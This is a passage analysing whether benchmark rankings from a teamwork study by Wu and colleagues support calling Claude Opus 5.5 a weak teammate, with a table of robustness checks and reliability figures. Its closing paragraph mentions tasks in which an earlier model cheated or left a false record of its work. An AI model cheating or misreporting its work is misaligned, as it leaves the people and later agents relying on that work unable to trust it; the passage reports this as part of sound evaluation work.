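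Claude Opus 5.5 led the general index in October 2026 but ranked fourth in the teamwork study by Wu and colleagues. The table lists checks for whether these rankings support the claim that it is a weak teammate.

| Check | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Index version | First on versions 4.3.2 and 5 | The general lead is not due to one version |
| Reasoning effort | Also last of the four leading models at high effort | Different settings do not explain the fall |
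| Score expected from the index | 72 expected, 71.0 measured | Opus is not weak at teamwork |
| Repeat runs | Scores from different runs correlate at 0.98 or more | Luck in single runs matters little overall |
| Shared tasks only | The higher-ranked entry wins 271 of 276 pairs | Scoring models on different tasks hardly affects the order |
| Private tasks | Kendall coefficient of 0.88 with the public tasks | Most of the order carries over to new tasks |
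| Size of the gaps | 5.6 points behind Gemini 4 Argon, 5.5 behind GPT-6 Astra, 3.5 behind GPT-6.1 Sol | The order of Opus and Sol is uncertain |
| Kind of task | Gaps of about three points or less without the takeover tasks | Much of the difference comes from one kind of teamwork |
| Second harness | Not part of the comparison | The order may differ in other software |

Only 80% of tests gave the same verdict in all three repeat runs, but averaging scores over many tests removes most of that variation. Wu and colleagues also report a reliability of 0.99 when they split the tasks into two halves. This figure covers all 24 ranked entries, some of which are the same model at different settings, and their scores are very far apart. Among the six leading models, reliability is closer to 0.86.

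The check on private tasks has a similar limit. A Kendall coefficient of 0.88 means about 94% of pairs are in the same order on the public and private tasks, and the pairs that switch order probably have similar scores. The public and private scores differ by 2.7 points on average, not much less than the 3.5-point gap between Opus and Sol.

The claim that Opus is a weak teammate therefore does not hold. The results support a narrower claim, that on these tasks and with these tools, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra are better teammates than Opus, largely because they are better at repairing work in which an earlier model cheated or left a false record. A company that wants a model to take over unfinished work should try those two first, in its own software. For other kinds of teamwork, the differences are small enough that a company could reasonably choose based on cost or performance on the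 job itself.
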